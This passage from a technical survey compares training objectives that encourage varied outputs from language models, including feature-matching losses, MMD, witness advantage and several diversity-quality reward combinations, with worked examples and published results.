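The condition can't hold for all distributions over text. A mean embedding with d numbers imposes d constraints, while a distribution over K answers has K − 1 free probabilities. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10³⁶ sequences of eight tokens, so a few thousand constraints can't determine the distribution. At best, the features can distinguish the distributions that a language model is likely to produce.

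The loss can be zero even when the model never gives a reference answer. For example, four metaphors might compare time to a river, a thief, a weaver and a teacher. River and thief have a similarity of 0.4, as do weaver and teacher, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.7. Half of the reference answers are "river" and half are "thief", while the model outputs "weaver" half the time and "teacher" half the time. The average similarity is 0.7 between two outputs, between two reference answers, and between an output and a reference answer. The outputs therefore have exactly the same mean embedding as the reference answers, and the loss is 0.7 − 1.4 + 0.7 = 0.

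Using ordinary distances instead of squared ones solves this problem. With embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two texts is 2 minus twice their similarity, so the feature-matching loss is the energy score with squared distances, up to a constant. De Bortoli and colleagues explain that the energy score is strictly proper when the exponent on the distance is between 0 and 2, but compares only means when the exponent is 2. With ordinary distances, where the exponent is 1, the correct model in the example scores 0.27 and the weaver-and-teacher model scores 0.50 (lower is better).

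Another solution is to use a different similarity function, such as the Gaussian kernel that De Bortoli and colleagues describe, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two embeddings and σ sets the scale. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. In the example with σ² = 0.3, the squared MMD is 0.40 instead of 0. But the scale has to suit the data. With σ² = 30, the squared MMD is only 0.0001, because at such a large scale the kernel falls almost linearly with the squared distance, so the MMD mainly compares means. Neither solution can distinguish two texts that the encoder gives the same embedding.

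### What whitening does to the penalty

In their main experiments, Jelassi and colleagues whiten the features before computing the loss. In theory, this brings the loss closer to cross-entropy. If the features only capture whether two answers are identical, whitening divides each squared error (p − q)² by q, so a given error counts more for a rare answer than for a common one. When the model is close to the reference, the loss is then about twice the KL divergence that cross-entropy training minimises.

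In practice, the program estimates the rescaling from the few outputs in the sampled set, and this has a surprising effect. Jelassi and colleagues prove that after whitening, any two different outputs in the set are at right angles, provided that their original embeddings are linearly independent, which is nearly always true when four outputs have embeddings with thousands of dimensions. The diversity term then depends only on exact repetition. If an embedding occurs k times in a set of n, the penalty for each copy is

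2(1 − 1/k) / (1 − 1/n)

With four outputs, this is 0 for a unique output, 1.33 for one that appears twice and 2 for one that appears four times. Only identical outputs are penalized, so two different river metaphors with a similarity of 0.95 receive no penalty. The toy calculation, in which features match only for identical answers, therefore describes the penalty in these experiments better than the general description of matching in feature space does. Identical outputs are more likely in these experiments than in most applications because the completions are only four or eight tokens long.

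Whitening also makes the alignment term too weak relative to the diversity term, because the few outputs in a set usually cover only a small part of the reference answer's embedding. Jelassi and colleagues compensate by scaling the vectors in the alignment term to length 1 while leaving the diversity term unchanged. They acknowledge that the resulting reward no longer corresponds to minimising a particular loss. The proof that α = 1 is the correct weight for the plain feature-matching loss therefore does not apply to this version.

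### Adding cross-entropy

Jelassi and colleagues can also add cross-entropy to the loss, with a weight γ. The plain feature-matching loss with α = 1 is always proper, and cross-entropy is strictly proper. Adding a strictly proper rule to a proper one gives a strictly proper rule, so with any positive γ the reference distribution is the only optimum, even if the features aren't rich enough to ensure this on their own. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, use the same fact to combine the energy score with a loss for bad decisions, which on its own would allow many wrong forecasts to tie for the best score.

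Adding cross-entropy only partly corrects for a wrong α. In the example with four possible answers, adding it with γ = 0.1 changes the optimal share of rivers from 100% to 97% at α = 0, and from 90% to 84% at α = 0.5. At α = 2, it reduces the share of nonsense only from 25% to 22%. Cross-entropy becomes very large as the probability of a reference answer approaches zero, so it keeps rare answers from disappearing when the diversity penalty is weighted too low. It is much less effective against noise, which raises the cross-entropy only by taking probability away from the reference answers.

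## What training runs with a reference answer show

Jelassi and colleagues found that energy-based fine-tuning made small models more accurate than supervised fine-tuning did, and usually brought them closer to the reference text. Its effect on variety is less certain, because they did not measure how similar the outputs were to one another. Two later studies of models trained with closely related losses give clearer evidence of what the diversity term does.

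### Models, data and baselines

Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. In a separate run, they trained it on 40,000 samples of raw Python code without questions or tests. For translation, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 human-translated sentence pairs. Each model generated four continuations per prompt, eight tokens long for code and four for translation.

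Because such short continuations are only fragments of an answer, the program cuts each training text at regular intervals and uses the text before each cut as a prompt and the next few tokens as the reference answer. A text of 1,024 tokens, cut every eight tokens, gives 127 prompts and 508 continuations. The diversity penalty in these experiments compares different ways to continue a line of code, not different programs.

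The two baselines were supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy and reinforcement learning with GRPO. GRPO sampled eight full answers per prompt and rewarded programs for passing all their tests and translations for their BLEU scores. Neither GRPO nor energy-based fine-tuning used a KL penalty.

### Results on code and translation

The table shows the best results for each method. The first two rows for each task measure fidelity on held-out data, and lower is better. Pass@1 is the share of programming problems a model solves with one sampled program, and pass@16 is the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts. Both are averaged over three benchmarks. COMET is a neural network's rating of translation quality.

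| | Base model | Supervised | Energy-based | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions: cross-entropy | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.207 | 0.774 |
| Feature-matching loss | 0.361 | 0.315 | 0.258 | 0.442 |
| Pass@1 | 42.4% | 45.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Pass@16 | 71.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Translation: cross-entropy | 1.870 | 1.782 | 1.670 | 2.454 |
| Feature-matching loss | 0.637 | 0.690 | 0.578 | 0.641 |
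| COMET, one sample | 0.611 | 0.696 | 0.713 | 0.691 |
| COMET, best of 16 | 0.745 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.761 |

On the programming questions, energy-based fine-tuning matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning without running any tests, and it had by far the lowest cross-entropy. Part of that came from including cross-entropy in the loss, since cross-entropy fell to about 0.21 with a weight γ of 0.1 and to about 0.25 with γ = 0. Even with γ = 0, feature matching reached a lower cross-entropy than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on cross-entropy directly.

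Jelassi and colleagues attribute this result to whitening, which makes their loss approximate cross-entropy when the model is already close to the reference distribution. That explains why cross-entropy falls, but not why it falls further than with direct training. The advantage in cross-entropy is also not general, since the two methods had almost the same cross-entropy on raw code (0.499 and 0.501). Their feature-matching loss was also almost the same (0.320 and 0.321), although energy-based fine-tuning solved more problems, with a pass@1 of 52.4% compared with 46.7%.

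The poor fidelity of reinforcement learning depends partly on the setup. One round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand lowered the model's final cross-entropy on the programming questions from 0.774 to 0.389, though this was still worse than the base model. A KL penalty would probably have reduced the damage further. Some of the poor translation results come from bad formatting. The model often gave a reasonable French sentence and then added a list of versions in other languages.

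The method also worked on larger models. On HumanEval, one of the programming benchmarks, accuracy rose from about 35% to 49% with 1.5 billion parameters, from 37% to 60% with 3 billion, and from 55% to 69% with 7 billion. The main drawback is training time. One pass through the programming questions took about 36 hours, compared with half an hour for supervised fine-tuning, though Jelassi and colleagues call the implementation under-optimised.

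### Indirect evidence of variety

Jelassi and colleagues report no mean pairwise similarity, Vendi score or count of different solutions. Their closest measure of diversity is pass@16, since extra attempts help only if they differ from the first. But pass@16 also rises when each attempt is more likely to succeed, so the fairest comparison is between models with the same pass@1. Energy-based fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both solved 51.0% of the programming problems with one attempt, but energy-based fine-tuning was 1.9 percentage points ahead after 16, which suggests its attempts had slightly more useful variety.

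The advantage of energy-based fine-tuning also differs between benchmarks. On HumanEval, it scored almost the same as reinforcement learning with one attempt and 5.5 points higher with 16, a difference of about nine of the 164 problems. On MultiPL-E, which tests programming languages absent from the training data, reinforcement learning scored higher with both one attempt and 16.

In translation, taking the best of 16 samples instead of a single one raised the COMET score by 0.099 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.082 for energy-based fine-tuning and 0.070 for reinforcement learning. The supervised model scored lower than the energy-based one with a single sample but matched it with the best of 16. Energy-based fine-tuning may therefore have preserved more variety than reinforcement learning, but there is no sign that it produced more variety than supervised fine-tuning.

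### Training without the diversity term

In the most direct test of the penalty, Jelassi and colleagues ran nine combinations per task, pairing diversity weights α of 0, 0.5 and 1 with cross-entropy weights γ of 0, 0.03 and 0.1. With γ = 0, cross-entropy fell steadily at α = 1 but rose during training at α = 0.5 and α = 0. This agrees with the calculation in the previous section, where the rarest answers disappear first if the penalty is underweighted. Cross-entropy is very sensitive to losing those answers.

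With γ = 0.1, cross-entropy fell at a similar rate for all three values of α. By this measure, a small amount of direct training on the reference text can largely make up for a weak diversity penalty. But these runs trained the model partly to reduce cross-entropy, so the similar rates don't show that the outputs were equally varied.

Accuracy changed much less than cross-entropy. On code, accuracy was only slightly lower when α was below 1 and γ was 0, but on translation, removing both the diversity term and cross-entropy clearly reduced quality. So the penalty improved fidelity more than accuracy, and a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the harm from a low α.

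Jelassi and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the feature-matching loss in the runs without cross-entropy. They write in their discussion that the loss falls faster with α below 1 than with α = 1, and suggest that less noisy gradients may be the reason. But in a caption to the coding results, they report that it rises at α = 0. The sweep is therefore good evidence about cross-entropy but not about the feature-matching loss, which the method is meant to minimise.

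### What whitening does in a set of four

These runs all used whitening, so their diversity term did not measure degrees of similarity. For example, suppose a set contains two outputs whose embeddings have length 1 and a similarity of 0.95. Each embedding is the sum of a part common to both outputs, with a squared length of 0.975, and a part that points in opposite directions for the two outputs, with a squared length of 0.025. Whitening scales both parts to length 1. The common parts then add 1 to the dot product and the opposite parts subtract 1, so the similarity becomes zero. An original similarity of 0.5 or 0.99 would give the same result.

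As explained in the previous section, the same happens in sets of four, so the penalty counts only exact repeats. It would again depend on how similar the outputs are only if there were more of them than the embeddings have dimensions.

A second example shows how much whitening shrinks the alignment term in small sets. Suppose the four original embeddings are at right angles to each other, and the reference has a similarity of 0.1 to one of them and 0 to the rest. Without a correction, the closest output gets an alignment reward of 0.8, compared with 8 for reproducing the reference exactly. Avoiding one repeat is worth 1.33, so the model gains more from varying its outputs than from moving towards the reference. Jelassi and colleagues found that the uncorrected version improved accuracy only moderately.

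Scaling the vectors in the alignment term to length 1 gives the closest output in the example a score of 2, enough to outweigh the penalty for one repeat. An exact copy of the reference would also score 2, so although the corrected term can rank the outputs in a set, its overall size no longer measures how close the set is to the reference. Jelassi and colleagues also tried normalising the diversity term, which halves the penalty for a pair to 0.67, and normalising only the reference vector, but neither worked as well.

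The corrected reward can still give nearly the right balance. In the example where 70% of reference answers are "river" and 30% are "thief", the calculated balance is 71% rivers, assuming four outputs per set, features that match only when answers are identical, and no bias from the baseline.

The whitened penalty may also explain why a feature network with random weights did only modest harm in the ablations. Even a random network gives identical texts the same embedding and gives different texts different embeddings, which is all this penalty requires. Only the alignment term depends on features that capture meaning. The ablations used γ = 0, so cross-entropy training could not hide the effect of poor features. Removing whitening, by contrast, was one of the two most harmful changes, so detecting exact repeats seems enough for continuations of eight tokens. For whole essays, where exact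 repeats are rare, the same penalty would almost always be zero.

### A similar loss for diffusion language models

*Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (Drobyshevskiy, Sudakov and colleagues, 2026) tested the diversity term more directly. A diffusion language model starts from masked or random text and fills in or revises many tokens at each step. Using fewer steps is faster but tends to give worse text, partly because the model chooses the tokens within a step independently of one another.

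They trained such models with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a family of losses that includes plain feature matching. Their version compares embeddings with a Gaussian kernel, which can detect differences between distributions that have the same mean, and doesn't use whitening. It keeps a separate embedding for every token position instead of one for the whole text. For models that work with discrete tokens, each estimate compares two generated texts, or four in one case, with one reference.

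Removing the term that penalises similarity between generated texts lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The effect was worse in continuous models, which refine vectors before turning them into words, and their outputs quickly collapsed. When these models learned to write general web text, training each output to reproduce the reference's features directly also caused collapse. These comparisons are stronger evidence for the diversity term than the sweep over α, because cross-entropy training could not make up for the missing term in the discrete models.

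Drobyshevskiy and colleagues also compared their Gaussian kernel with the plain dot product. For discrete models writing web text, the Gaussian kernel with separate token embeddings was best, followed by the Gaussian kernel with one embedding per text, then the dot product. In continuous models, the benefit was sometimes small. The kernel's scale also needed tuning, and the chosen values ranged from 10 to 3,330 depending on the model and task.

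To compare the quality of web text, they used perplexity under GPT-2 Large, which is lower when that model finds the text more predictable. Repetitive text can also score well, so they chose the results in which the entropy of each model's words was closest to that of real text:

| Perplexity after | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 282.5 | 127.3 | 73.6 |
| IDLM, an earlier training method | 56.2 | 33.8 | 29.3 |
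| MMD training | 43.5 | 26.8 | 21.5 |

MMD training gave about 17% to 21% lower perplexity than IDLM when word entropy exactly matched that of real text, so the gain didn't come from a less varied vocabulary. But word entropy measures variety within a text, not whether two texts have the same content.

On GSM8K, MMD training raised a continuous model's accuracy from 13.8% to 27.5% with eight steps, and from 31.6% to 35.2% with 64. Accuracy over several attempts also improved, but the improvement shrank as the number of attempts grew. This suggests that the method mainly improved individual attempts and did little to widen the range of solutions.

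The training can take little compute. Drobyshevskiy and colleagues trained two versions of a 16-billion-parameter model for 400 steps each, one for mathematics and one for code. On eight GPUs, this took 13 minutes for mathematics and 19 minutes for code. The mathematics version generated 10% to 17% more tokens per step with similar or higher accuracy. The code version's accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.9% on one benchmark and from 79.2% to 83.0% on another.

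### Matching a distribution stated in the prompt

When the target distribution is known exactly, fidelity can be measured directly. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct prompts that described a distribution and asked for one sample from it. The model usually described the distributions correctly but sampled from them badly. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Matching this coin requires less varied outputs, so a penalty that only discouraged similar outputs would make the model worse.

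Their *witness advantage* rewards each output in proportion to how much the rest of the set underproduces its outcome:

Aᵢ = 2[p(yᵢ) − f(yᵢ)]

Here p(yᵢ) is the target probability of the outcome yᵢ, and f(yᵢ) is the fraction of the other outputs in the set that have the same outcome. This is the feature-matching reward with features that match only when two answers are identical. The target probability replaces the similarity to a reference answer, and f(yᵢ) is the diversity penalty.

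Suppose the target gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a set of six outputs contains three As, one B, one C and one invalid answer. For each A, two of the other five outputs are also A, so its reward is 2(0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2. B gets 0.6, C gets 0.4 and the invalid answer gets 0. GRPO then subtracts the average reward of 0.27, which makes the values for A and the invalid answer negative.

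Subtracting the average adds a bias towards fewer outcomes, as shown in the previous section's calculations for sets of four and 16. Arabi and colleagues prove that with G outputs per set, this bias shifts the optimum by at most 1/(G − 2) in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. They used 64 outputs per set, so the shift is at most about 0.016. With two outputs per set, the optimum is to always give the most likely outcome.

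They trained on five families of distributions, including biased coins and Poisson distributions, and tested the model on 100 targets from five other families. The table shows the median distance from the target, minus the distance a perfect sampler would have by chance. It also gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| Method | Excess distance | MMLU | IFEval |
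|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised cross-entropy | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The witness advantage gave the lowest error on unfamiliar distributions and left general abilities almost unchanged. But it removed only 36% of the original error, so the model was still far from a reliable sampler. Supervised cross-entropy had a lower error on familiar families with new parameters (0.094 compared with 0.161), but it greatly reduced general ability. The witness runs also had a small KL penalty, which may have helped preserve those abilities.

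Two simpler rewards show why the size of each output's reward matters. The first divided 256 outputs into four groups of 64 and gave every output in a group the same score for how well that group matched the target. On most training distributions, the error was the same at the end of training as at the start. The second reward depended only on whether an outcome was too common or too rare. It worked almost as well as the full reward on most targets but failed on distributions with many rare outcomes, where the median distance was 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward. With 64 outputs per set, an outcome with a target probability of 0.1% keeps a positive expected reward until the model produces it about 1.1% of the time.

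The failure of the shared score is consistent with the diffusion experiments, where only the two or four texts in an estimate shared a reward. A reward shared by so few texts gives much more information about each of them than one shared by 64. The diffusion method also used an unbiased estimate of its loss, whereas the distance between a finite group and its target is above zero even for a perfect sampler.

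The witness advantage also worked on more practical tasks. Arabi and colleagues trained the model to draw balls from described urns and to answer opinion questions in the proportions reported for a country. Training removed 80% to 92% of the excess distance on new prompts of the same kinds, and 61% to 72% on the book preferences of demographic groups, a task absent from training. When the prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them, for example from the respondent's country, training removed 56% to 69%. MMLU fell by 2.1 percentage points.

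So far, the method requires a finite list of outcomes with known probabilities. For free text, Arabi and colleagues propose representing the target with example answers and measuring the similarity of two answers with a kernel. If the kernel is the dot product of the answers' embeddings, the reward would be the unwhitened feature-matching reward.

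## Combining the penalty with a quality score

Many tasks have no reference answers, only a quality reward for each output. A reward model or an automatic check gives no information about how varied the good answers should be, so the argument that fixes the penalty's weight no longer applies. The developer has to decide how much quality to give up for a given gain in variety.

Most published methods subtract the penalty from the quality score, multiply quality by diversity, reward diversity only above a quality threshold, or aim for a fixed level of diversity.

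### The rules on one batch

In the earlier batch, A, B and C are near-paraphrases and D is off topic. In this example, their quality scores are 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.3, and S is each output's average similarity to the other three.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality Q | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Similarity S | 0.683 | 0.707 | 0.657 | 0.200 |
| Subtract, λ = 1: Q − S | 0.217 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.100 |
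| Subtract, λ = 1.5: Q − 1.5S | −0.125 | −0.210 | −0.185 | 0 |
| Multiply: Q × (1 − S) | 0.285 | 0.249 | 0.275 | 0.240 |
| Threshold: Q + (1 − S) if Q ≥ 0.5, otherwise Q | 1.217 | 1.143 | 1.143 | 0.300 |

Under subtraction, D has the lowest reward at λ = 1 and the highest at λ = 1.5. It overtakes B and C just below λ = 1.1 and A at λ = 1.24, so a small increase in λ moves it from last to first. These thresholds depend on the quality scale. If the same judge scored from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, D would overtake A at λ = 12.4.

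*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) combines accuracy and diversity in a weighted average, δ times accuracy plus (1 − δ) times diversity. This is equivalent to subtracting the penalty with λ = (1 − δ)/δ, so D would score higher than A once δ falls below about 0.45.

Multiplying quality by diversity leaves no weight to tune, and an answer with zero quality gets zero reward however unusual it is. D again has the lowest reward, but narrowly. It has a third of A's quality and 2.5 times A's diversity, so it would have the highest reward if its quality were 0.36.

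Combining the two by multiplication requires a quality score with a meaningful zero. Multiplying all the qualities by 10 doesn't change the ranking, but adding a constant does. If every quality is 1 point higher, D scores 1.04 and A only 0.60, whereas if the penalty is subtracted, GRPO's group average cancels the extra point. With negative scores, which many reward models produce, a bad answer that differs from the others gets a lower reward than an equally bad one that repeats them.

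With a threshold of 0.5, D gets no credit for diversity and can't overtake the others at any weight. This works only if the program adds a bonus to the answers that pass. If it instead subtracts a similarity penalty from those answers alone, D is not penalized and overtakes A at λ = 0.88, a lower weight than under plain subtraction. Among answers that pass, diversity can still make up for lower quality. An answer with quality 0.5 and similarity 0.2 would outscore A once the weight of the bonus passed 0.83.

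Under the fourth rule, the developer sets a target similarity instead of a weight. A program could aim for a mean pairwise similarity of 0.5, for example, raising λ when batches are more alike than that and lowering it when they are less alike. The mean for this batch is 0.562, so the program would raise λ. The developer no longer has to guess a weight but has to know how diverse a set of good answers can be.

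### Where training settles

A single batch shows which outputs an update favours but not where training ends. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers with qualities of 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and that similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. Subtraction at the level of the whole set then maximises

Σ p(y) q(y) − λ Σ p(y)²

where p(y) is an answer's probability and q(y) its quality. The second sum is the chance that two samples coincide. At the optimum, q − 2λp equals the same constant c for every answer the model still gives, so p = (q − c)/2λ. Answers with a quality below c get no probability.

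| λ | Quality 1 | Quality 0.9 | Quality 0.2 | Quality 0 | Expected quality | Chance of coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 53% | 47% | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 48% | 43% | 8% | 0 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 37% | 34% | 17% | 12% | 0.71 | 0.30 |

Up to λ = 0.05, the model gives only the best answer. Between 0.05 and 0.75, it divides its outputs between the two good answers with almost no loss of quality. Above 0.75 the poor answer appears, and above 1.05 the worthless one does too. These are set-level weights. In the per-output form Q − λS, the thresholds are twice as large.

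The safe range for the penalty weight λ depends on the prompt. An answer of quality b appears once 2λ exceeds the sum of the gaps between b and each better answer. With ten good answers of quality 0.9, an answer of quality 0.2 appears only when λ exceeds 3.5. With one right answer of quality 1, wrong answers of quality 0 appear as soon as λ exceeds 0.5. A weight that suits brainstorming can therefore make a model give wrong answers to factual questions in the same training run.

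A fixed diversity target has the same weakness. If a prompt has only two good answers, two independent samples of good answers will match at least half the time, so a target match rate of 0.3 forces the model to give some bad answers.

With multiplication, the shares settle where q(1 − p) is equal for all the answers in use. For the four answers, this gives the good ones 53% and 47% of the outputs and the others none, with an expected quality of 0.95. Multiplication is less safe when only one good answer exists. With one answer of quality 1 and one of quality 0.2, the poor one gets 17% of the outputs, because the reward for the good answer approaches zero as the model gives it more often. This can't happen if every wrong answer scores exactly zero. In the four-answer example, a threshold bonus is safer still, since even a very large weight only divides the outputs evenly between the two good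 answers.

### Subtraction with a determinant

Chen and colleagues' method, DQO, adds α times the logarithm of the similarity matrix's determinant to the total quality of the set. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities inside them, this sum has a geometric interpretation. Each output is a vector whose direction is its embedding and whose length grows with its quality. If training includes a KL penalty with weight α, the best policy favours sets whose vectors span a large volume. Improving the outputs or making them more different from one another can increase this volume.

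In the city-recommendation test, the model named two different cities in 100 answers after training on quality alone, and the chance that two answers named the same city was about 94%. With average distance, the figures were four cities and about 38%, and with DQO they were 11 cities and about 29%.

Chen and colleagues then varied α on two tasks with four outputs per prompt. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to follow instructions and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table shows the share of distinct four-word sequences among ten answers, the quality of a single answer, and the best quality among ten. Quality is a reward model's score for instruction following and the percentage of problems solved for mathematics.

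| | Instructions: distinct | One answer | Best of ten | Mathematics: distinct | One answer | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.32 | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.84 | 8.79 | 0.33 | 74.6% | 89.2% |
| α = 1 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.73 | 0.42 | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| α = 2 | 0.82 | 5.42 | 8.69 | 0.54 | 76.7% | 92.7% |
| α = 5 | – | – | – | 0.62 | 77.7% | 93.3% |

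For instructions, a moderate weight improved both quality and diversity, while α = 2 lowered the quality of a single answer. The best of ten answers still beat the baseline, because a more varied set is more likely to include a very good answer. In mathematics, accuracy did not fall even at α = 5.

Changing the constant that DQO adds to the diagonal of the similarity matrix did much more damage than raising α. When Chen and colleagues reduced it from 1 to 0.1 with α = 1, the quality of a single answer on the instruction task fell from 6.56 to 3.44, and the share of distinct sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96. In mathematics with α = 2, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 63.5%. (They report 6.56 in this comparison and 5.92 in the sweep for what appears to be the same instruction model, so scores are comparable only within each experiment.)

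In the example batch, the constant strongly affects how large α must be for D to overtake A. DQO credits each output with the change in the logarithm from removing it. With a constant of 1, the credits are 0.34 for A and 0.68 for D, and D overtakes A only when α exceeds 1.81. With a constant of 0.1, near-duplicates reduce the logarithm far more. A's credit falls to −1.40 and D's to 0.03, and D overtakes A at α = 0.42. The constant therefore acts as a second diversity weight. An α of 1 is below the threshold with the larger constant but well above it with the smaller one, which is consistent with the collapse on the instruction task. At α = 0.5, the smaller constant reduced quality only from 6.47 to 6.04.

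How a method measures variety also affects output quality. On the instruction task, Chen and colleagues compared DQO with an earlier method that rewards entropy over individual tokens. The entropy method produced slightly more distinct sequences (0.75, compared with 0.69 for DQO), but it scored only 4.71 for quality, compared with 5.92 for DQO and 5.65 for training on quality alone.

### Dividing by similarity

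*DRA-GRPO* divides each output's reward by the sum of its row in the similarity matrix, including the 1 for its similarity to itself. In the example, the sums are 3.05, 3.12, 2.97 and 1.60, so the adjusted rewards are 0.295, 0.272, 0.269 and 0.188. This helps D less than multiplying by 1 − S would. If no similarity is negative, each sum lies between 1, for an output that resembles no other, and n, for one identical to all the others, so the division can raise one output's reward relative to another's by at most a factor of n.

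The justification for dividing by the row sum comes from survey statistics. A survey that samples city dwellers at twice the rate of villagers corrects for this by giving each villager's answer twice the weight. A model also produces some kinds of solution more often than others, so ordinary training reinforces those kinds more. An output's row sum estimates how common similar outputs are, and dividing by it gives each kind of solution about the same total influence when rewards are equal.

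In a large batch, an answer's row sum is proportional to its probability p, so its adjusted reward is proportional to q/p. Training settles where this reward is equal for all answers, which means the model gives each answer with probability proportional to its quality. For the four answers above, these probabilities are about 48%, 43%, 10% and 0, and the expected quality is 0.88.

A pass-or-fail reward leads to an even split among all correct answers. When quality is graded, a mediocre answer keeps a share no matter how many better answers exist. The correction is weaker in a batch of four because an output's similarity to itself makes up much of the sum. As a result, the answer of quality 0.2 disappears again.

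In the experiments, training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 7,000 mathematics problems cost about $55. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 54.8% to 56.7% with GRPO, and from 56.0% to 58.2% with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy rose from 73.3% to 74.1%.

These gains are so small that they could come from a few problems. With GRPO, accuracy rose by 6.7 percentage points on AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 problems. That is two more problems solved, and it accounts for 1.3 points of the 1.9-point average gain. The evidence is consistent with a small benefit and shows no sign of a loss.

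### Multiplying by the share of distinct answers

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that developed *SetPO*) presents Darling, a method that also multiplies quality by diversity but measures diversity with a classifier instead of cosine similarity. The classifier, trained on human labels, judges whether two answers are equivalent, and an output's diversity is the share of the other outputs that differ from it. If only two of four programming jokes are equivalent because they use the same pun, each of those two has a diversity of 2/3, and each of the others has a diversity of 1.

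The team trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot users, generating eight outputs per prompt and scoring their quality with a reward model. The win rate in the table comes from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o compares answers and a correction removes the advantage of longer ones. The number of distinct answers comes from NoveltyBench.

| | 8B: win rate | 8B: distinct answers | 70B: win rate | 70B: distinct answers |
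|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Quality and variety both rose, but not only because of the penalty. Darling also stops dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies noise when a reward model gives all the answers similar scores. In a separate test on the smaller model, that change alone raised GRPO's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%. On another benchmark, for creative writing, it raised the win rate from 61.1% to 68.1%, compared with 68.8% for Darling. Most of the improvement in quality therefore came from removing the division. This change doesn't explain the improvement in variety, since GRPO without the division still gave only 2.28 distinct answers.

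Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them made little difference. When Li and colleagues added them, after rescaling each to the same mean and spread, the win rate was 53.2%, compared with 55.2% for multiplication, and the number of distinct answers was 5.23, compared with 5.49. The result for creative writing was about the same. Li and colleagues preferred multiplication mainly because it needs no weights. On a set of hard prompts, GRPO won 33.9% of comparisons, the additive version 32.7% and Darling 31.1%, although the margins of error overlap.

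Multiplying quality by diversity also gives less protection against bad answers when outputs are sorted into groups. If the classifier treats A, B and C as equivalent, each has a diversity of 1/3 and the off-topic answer D has a diversity of 1, so A and D both score 0.30. The average for the four outputs is about 0.29, so training makes D more common. With seven paraphrases and one off-topic answer, D needs a quality of only 0.13 to match A. Multiplication still prevents training from promoting worthless answers, but it can promote a weak one when all the other outputs are equivalent.

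This problem disappears in mathematics, where a wrong answer scores zero. On four competition benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 26.9% of problems in a single attempt, up from 23.4% with GRPO, and solved 61.0% at least once in 128 attempts, up from 53.4%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 percentage points. The smaller model gained most on the hardest benchmark, where its success rate over 128 attempts rose from 26.7% to 39.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to wider exploration during training. A model that tries several approaches is more likely to find one that works, and GRPO can reinforce a solution only after the model has produced it.

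### Credit only for correct answers

HDPO, the method in *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses the threshold rule. The model first lists up to five outlines of possible solutions, then selects one and works it out. The diversity term is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the outlines, and a response earns it only if the final answer is correct. HDPO therefore measures similarity within one output rather than across several.

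The weight of the reward for variety stays at zero for the first 20 of 200 training steps, then rises along a sine curve to its maximum μ. This lets the model learn to solve problems before that reward becomes large. The full method also rewards the model for selecting the outline it wrote with the most confidence.

On nine benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 62.0% of problems at least once in three attempts, compared with 53.7% for GRPO. But HDPO also began with training on worked examples from a much larger model. Removing individual parts gives a better estimate of what the diversity term contributed:

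| | AIME 2025 | MATH | OlympiadBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31.7% | 93.3% | 64.8% | 69.9% |
| Full weight from the start | 30.5% | 91.8% | 63.4% | 68.2% |
| No diversity term | 27.2% | 90.2% | 60.2% | 66.3% |

The term added 3 to 5 percentage points, 1 to 2 of which came from the gradual increase. Cao and colleagues got the best results on OlympiadBench with the weight μ set to 0.5. Training was less stable at 0.3 and 0.7, and they report that too high a weight favored variety over correctness.

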